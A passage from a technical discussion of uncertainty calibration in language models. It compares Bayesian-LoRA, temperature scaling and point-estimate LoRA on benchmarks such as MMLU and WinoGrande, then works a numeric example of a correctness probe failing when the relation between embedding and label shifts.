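| Bayesian-LoRA | 5.7% | 6.7% | 15.2% | 1.28 |

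On the MMLU questions, all five methods were right about 42% to 43% of the time, but point-estimate LoRA's average confidence was about 78%. Bayesian-LoRA cut this gap between confidence and accuracy by more than half. Temperature scaling, which needs only one extra number, achieved most of the same reduction. Bayesian-LoRA was also trained with label smoothing, which penalises extreme probabilities and may explain some of the improvement.

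Neither method's confidence was very useful on these questions. Assigning equal probability to each of the four possible answers gives a cross-entropy of 1.39. Point-estimate LoRA's cross-entropy was much higher than this, and Bayesian-LoRA's was only slightly lower.

The last-layer result on engineering questions is weak evidence for any conclusion about last layers until someone repeats the measurement. It appears to show that uncertainty in the head alone is not enough under a large shift, but the reported calibration error and cross-entropy don't fit together well. An accuracy of 38.9% and a calibration error of 39.7% imply an average confidence of about 79%. If the rest of the probability were spread evenly over the other answers, the cross-entropy would be about 1.7, well above the reported 1.27.

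Bayesian-LoRA's advantage was also uneven on familiar questions, where it had the lowest calibration error on two of six benchmarks. On the smaller version of WinoGrande, a task with two possible answers, it cut the calibration error from 30.8% to 4.9%. But its cross-entropy was 0.79, worse than the 0.69 from always assigning each answer a probability of one half, so it must still have assigned very high probabilities to some wrong answers.

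The method scales to larger models. On mathematics problems, it reduced the calibration error of a 14-billion-weight model from 12.2% to 5.8% and that of a 30-billion-weight model from 9.0% to 6.3%, without lowering accuracy. Training took 1.2 times as long as ordinary LoRA, and prediction with four samples took 2.8 times as long. Developers can avoid the slower prediction by merging the average adapter into the model, but the result is again a point estimate.

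### When the relation between embedding and label changes

All these methods describe uncertainty about an embedding or about weights inferred from past examples. In a new setting, both uncertainties can be small even though the relation between embedding and label has changed. Suppose a probe, a linear head on a language model's internal embedding, predicts whether the model's answer is correct. A high first coordinate might accompany correct answers on science questions but reflect only a fluent style on legal questions, with half of the fluent answers wrong.

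If the coordinate has mean 2 and variance 0.25, and the probe's weight has mean 2 and variance 0.01, then the logit has mean 4 and variance 1.04, and the averaged confidence is 0.967. This may be well calibrated on science questions, but the probe would be right only half the time on the legal ones. The embedding is not unusual, so a distance-based variance would not rise either. More science questions would narrow the weight's posterior and raise the confidence slightly.

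The drift term q in the closed-form head allows for a changing relation by treating the correct weights as moving over time, but q has to be the right size. Lowering the probe's confidence to 0.6 would require raising the weight's variance from 0.01 to nearly 60, which would make the probe equally unsure about the science questions it handles well. A few dozen labelled legal answers would reveal the problem more directly, and a developer could use them to refit the probe.
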